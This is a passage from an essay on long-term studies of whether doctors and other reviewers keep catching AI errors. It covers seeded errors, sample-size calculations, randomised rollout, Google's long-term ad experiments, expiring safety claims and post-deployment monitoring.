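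Doctors should agree to take part beforehand. The hospital can tell them that it will occasionally add fictional patients over the next two years, without saying when. Some researchers explain everything afterwards instead. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a researcher hired 450 online workers to sort images with help from AI, then debriefed them and let them withdraw their data. One worker did. Debriefing participants afterwards is harder in a study with several waves, because after the first debriefing they would all expect another test.

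Because the patients are fictional, a missed error also harms no one, provided the booking software recognises them and gives them no appointments. Someone outside the study team should hold the list of planted cases and remove every one at the end of each wave. The tests still take up doctors' time, so the hospital needs a rule for stopping them if real patients start to wait longer. In software development, the test should run on a separate copy of the code, because a planted flaw could otherwise reach customers.

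While the test runs, researchers record whether each doctor corrects the omission before deciding how urgent the case is. They should also count false alarms, since a doctor who distrusts every summary would catch every error.

Seeding can make people more alert. In an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched screens for two rare letters. When the researchers mixed 50 seeded screens into 150 ordinary ones, the share of ordinary targets they found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. The gain was clear for the letter that appeared most often among the seeds, even when participants received no feedback. Pistillo and colleagues likewise expect seeded tests to overstate how much reviewers catch in real work.

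The hospital can limit this problem by planting few errors, giving feedback only at the end of a wave, and planting no errors for a random quarter of the doctors. If those doctors open the original letters about as often as the others do, seeding probably hasn't changed behavior much. A change in the catch rate between waves is also more trustworthy than the rate in any one wave, as long as seeding makes doctors about equally alert each time.

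Researchers can add a comparison with human work by varying whether an error is attributed to a person or to AI. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to one or the other. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, the participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, and they were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if it supposedly came from AI. Repeating the study every year with the same teachers would show whether this gap grows and whether they become less careful with grades from either source.

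If software takes over some of the checking, the study should test the software's checking too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, the kind of error the hospital worries about. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up one figure per financial brief caught about a third of the planted errors, but with nine lookups it caught them all. An organisation that cut lookups to save money could therefore catch fewer errors even if nobody's habits changed.

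Doctors should also take some tests with the software checker switched off. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain why with a mathematical model of an organisation that decides how much checking practice to give its staff. In their numerical illustration, a better software checker raises the joint catch rate from 86.8% to 99.3%, so the organisation stops paying for practice. When the better checker first fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weaker checker. These figures are modelled, not observed, but a test that always left the checker on couldn't detect such a decline.

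### How many errors are enough?

Suppose the hospital wants to be able to tell a catch rate of 80% in one wave from 60% in another. The usual approximation for the number of errors it needs in each wave is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting a real change of this size. With 0.8 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 errors per wave. To detect a smaller fall, from 80% to 70%, the hospital would need about 290.

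If 1% of summaries contain an error, someone would have to compare about 8,000 summaries with the original letters to find 80 natural errors. Real error rates depend on what researchers count. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical notes that measured errors per sentence, with rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions. A whole summary is more likely than a single sentence to contain an error, though many omissions won't involve a warning sign.

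Seeding removes the need for that search, but the hospital still needs many ordinary summaries to keep errors rare. If it adds 80 seeded errors to 800 real summaries, the error rate rises from 1% to 10%, and doctors may notice. If it adds them to 8,000, the rate rises only to about 2%. With 80 doctors, each would see 100 real summaries and one seeded error, which a busy clinic could manage in a few weeks.

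The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but errors seen by the same doctor aren't, because a careless doctor may miss all of hers. Suppose eight doctors see ten errors each, and two errors seen by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, so the hospital would need about 220 errors instead of 80. Testing the same doctors in both waves offsets some of this increase, because stable differences between doctors cancel out.

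### Randomised start dates

A hospital that introduces its system in stages can assign start dates at random, so that the early starters aren't just the keenest doctors. Suppose it randomly divides 240 doctors into three groups of 80, which start in January, April and July. In July it tests all of them in the same week, on the same version of the system. If the January group catches 60% of the planted errors, the April group 70% and the July group 80%, enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the difference, because chance decided who started first. The timing of the test can't explain it either, because it was the same for all three groups.

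However, the January group also learned on an older version. Suppose that version left something out of one summary in ten, and the July version leaves something out of one in a hundred. The January doctors then had many more chances to discover where the system fails than the July doctors will get. The 20-point difference is therefore the effect of six months' experience with that spring's versions, and the July group might decline more steeply by the following January. Keeping some doctors on the old version would separate the effect of experience from the effect of the version, but that is hard to justify if the new one is safer.

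Doctors who are waiting to start may also pick up habits from colleagues or practise on a chatbot at home. If the hospital randomises whole departments instead of individual doctors, fewer habits will spread between the groups, but the study will need more doctors because those in the same department tend to behave alike.

### Google's experiments with a common test period

Google's advertising researchers wanted to know whether people learn to ignore ads or to pay more attention to them. In an ordinary A/B test, a company shows one version of a page to a random group of users and another to a second group. But if one group sees more ads for months, its clicks reflect both the number of ads on the page today and what users have learned from earlier ones. Seasons and product updates can change the effect of today's ads by more than the size of the learning effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang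 (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it basically impossible to remove such changes with statistical models, so they changed the experiment.

After a treatment that usually lasted about three months, the researchers showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what the groups had seen before. This gave reliable results, but only at the end. To follow the learning as it happened, they ran a second experiment alongside the first. Every day, they showed the changed ads to a fresh random sample of users who had almost always seen the ordinary ones, and compared this sample with the users who had seen the changed ads for weeks. Both groups saw the same kind of page on the same day, so only their histories differed.

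Across ten changes to Google's ad system, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, rising when the ads were good and falling when they were poor. Google used the results to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and found that this benefited both users and the business. A short test might have supported showing more ads instead, because more ads can bring in more money until people learn to ignore them.

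The conference paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) presents its method as suitable for subjects other than advertising. An AI company could use it to find out whether months of automated approval make people worse at spotting dangerous commands. The company would randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to automated approval and half to manual approval for three months. Everyone would then use manual approval for a week, with a few planted dangerous commands that couldn't run. If the people who had used manual approval throughout caught 15% of the planted commands and the others caught 10%, the earlier three months would explain the difference.

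Google had some advantages that this company wouldn't. Google could easily count clicks, but the company would have to plant errors to measure how often people catch them. Most people in the ad experiments had presumably used search engines for years, so the researchers were measuring how people adjusted to a familiar product. We don't know whether the rate at which people check AI also levels off within months. Google identified users by cookies, small files stored in the browser, so anyone who deleted them would look like a new user.

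*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a quicker method that Microsoft uses. It measures time from when each user first encounters the change, so people who join late can still contribute. If Microsoft finds signs of learning, it usually recommends a longer experiment. The method has no newly exposed group for comparison on the same day, so a seasonal change could look like learning. It could still help an AI company decide which questions deserve a two-year study.

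### Safety claims with an expiry date

After the first test, the hospital might write in its risk register: "Doctors review every AI summary, so omissions will not delay urgent care." GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* argues that an organisation should have to show that reviewers catch realistic failures under their normal working conditions, and should tie its approval to a specific version. With invented figures, a better claim would be:

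> In spring 2027, 80 doctors at this hospital, 25 of whom had not wanted the system, caught 64 of 80 seeded omissions (80%, 95% confidence interval 70% to 87%). They had used version 4 for up to three months and could open the original letter with one click. After two years of use, we expect doctors to catch between 50% and 85%. This claim expires on 30 June 2028. We will run a new study sooner if the supplier changes the model or the screen, if other staff start using the summaries, if doctors catch 12 or fewer of 20 seeded omissions in a quarterly check, or if an omission delays an urgent patient.

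The range for mature use is a forecast, so the hospital should explain its choice. The lower end might come from the steepest decline in any group the hospital has followed so far, and the upper end allows for doctors who learn where the system fails. If 3% of summaries omit a warning sign, the forecast is that doctors will miss between 4.5 and 15 omissions per 1,000 summaries. A hospital that couldn't accept 15 should add another safeguard now, without waiting to see the actual number.

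Other professions already limit how long they assume a person's skill lasts. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which airline pilots may not fly a type of aircraft unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in it in the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they resume. These rules mostly measure the amount of practice, though reactor operators also take an annual test. The hospital's claim would depend on how many errors its doctors catch, which is closer to what patients need.

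### Three objections to long studies

AI products change every few months, so a two-year study may describe a system that nobody uses by the time the study ends. This concern is largely valid for the catch rate itself, but the hospital can publish each wave's results as it finishes and use short tests to find out when an old result no longer holds.

Dolin, Li and colleagues propose monitoring of this kind for medical AI in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), using formal statistical tests that need few labelled examples. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They also recommend separate tests for a change in the data a system receives and for a decline in its performance. A hospital could add a third test for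 whether its doctors are checking the system's output less.

Following use as it matures might take little more than the quarterly check in the hospital's claim, which triggers a new study if doctors catch 12 or fewer of 20 errors. If doctors still catch 80% of errors, the check has only about a 3% chance of triggering an unnecessary study. If their catch rate has fallen to 60%, one check has a 58% chance of detecting the drop, and two checks have an 83% chance. The hospital might also learn how fast habits change, which could stay useful after the product has changed, although nobody has yet shown that habits carry over from one AI system to the next.

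Detailed logs of people's work can also expose patients' private information and employees' mistakes. A seeded test avoids much of this because the patients are fictional. Researchers need to record only the date, the version, a code for the doctor and whether she caught the error. Doctors may still worry that a low score will count against them, which could make them unusually careful during the study. The hospital can reduce both problems by having an outside team keep the individual scores and report only on groups. Very small groups need extra care. In the museum panel, for instance, a result for "collection researchers" would have described two people.

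The most serious objection is that AI companies hold most of the data and decide who sees it, but the hospital doesn't need their permission to add fictional patients to its own queue. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which developers track the system's stability and the organisations that adopt it evaluate safety in their own work. It acknowledges that organisations often can't combine their data, and that solving the privacy and technical problems will require many parties to cooperate. Hospitals could start by sharing how many errors they planted and how many of those were caught, since these counts contain no patient data.

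Outsiders have fewer ways to study consumer chatbots. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting reports from individual users to reveal patterns that no single user could see. These reports could show which errors people run into, but not what share of errors they catch, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed.

Companies could also publish more of what they already know. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record each defect in a sample of AI-generated research work, what kind of human review the work had, and whether anyone found the defect during review, afterwards or only once the work was in use. If reviewers found 30 defects and 20 more turned up later, they caught at most 60%, since others may remain undiscovered. *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* (Collis) describes how Facebook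 has for years kept a group of users who don't receive its experimental changes, and how researchers used that group in a nine-year study of advertising. An AI company could similarly keep a small random group on old default settings, if those are safe, and let researchers test that group.

Voluntary access limits what outside researchers can learn. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment of AI companies' internal use of agents so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. They also found no published test of how well the people who review agents' activity inside these companies catch seeded flaws. They recommend that a US government centre set a common standard, under which companies would report the share of seeded flaws that get past both software and people. Companies could report confidentially, and independent assessors or government staff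 would check the figures. Until companies have to do something like this, hospitals and other employers will be able to run better long-term studies of their own staff than outsiders can run of the public.
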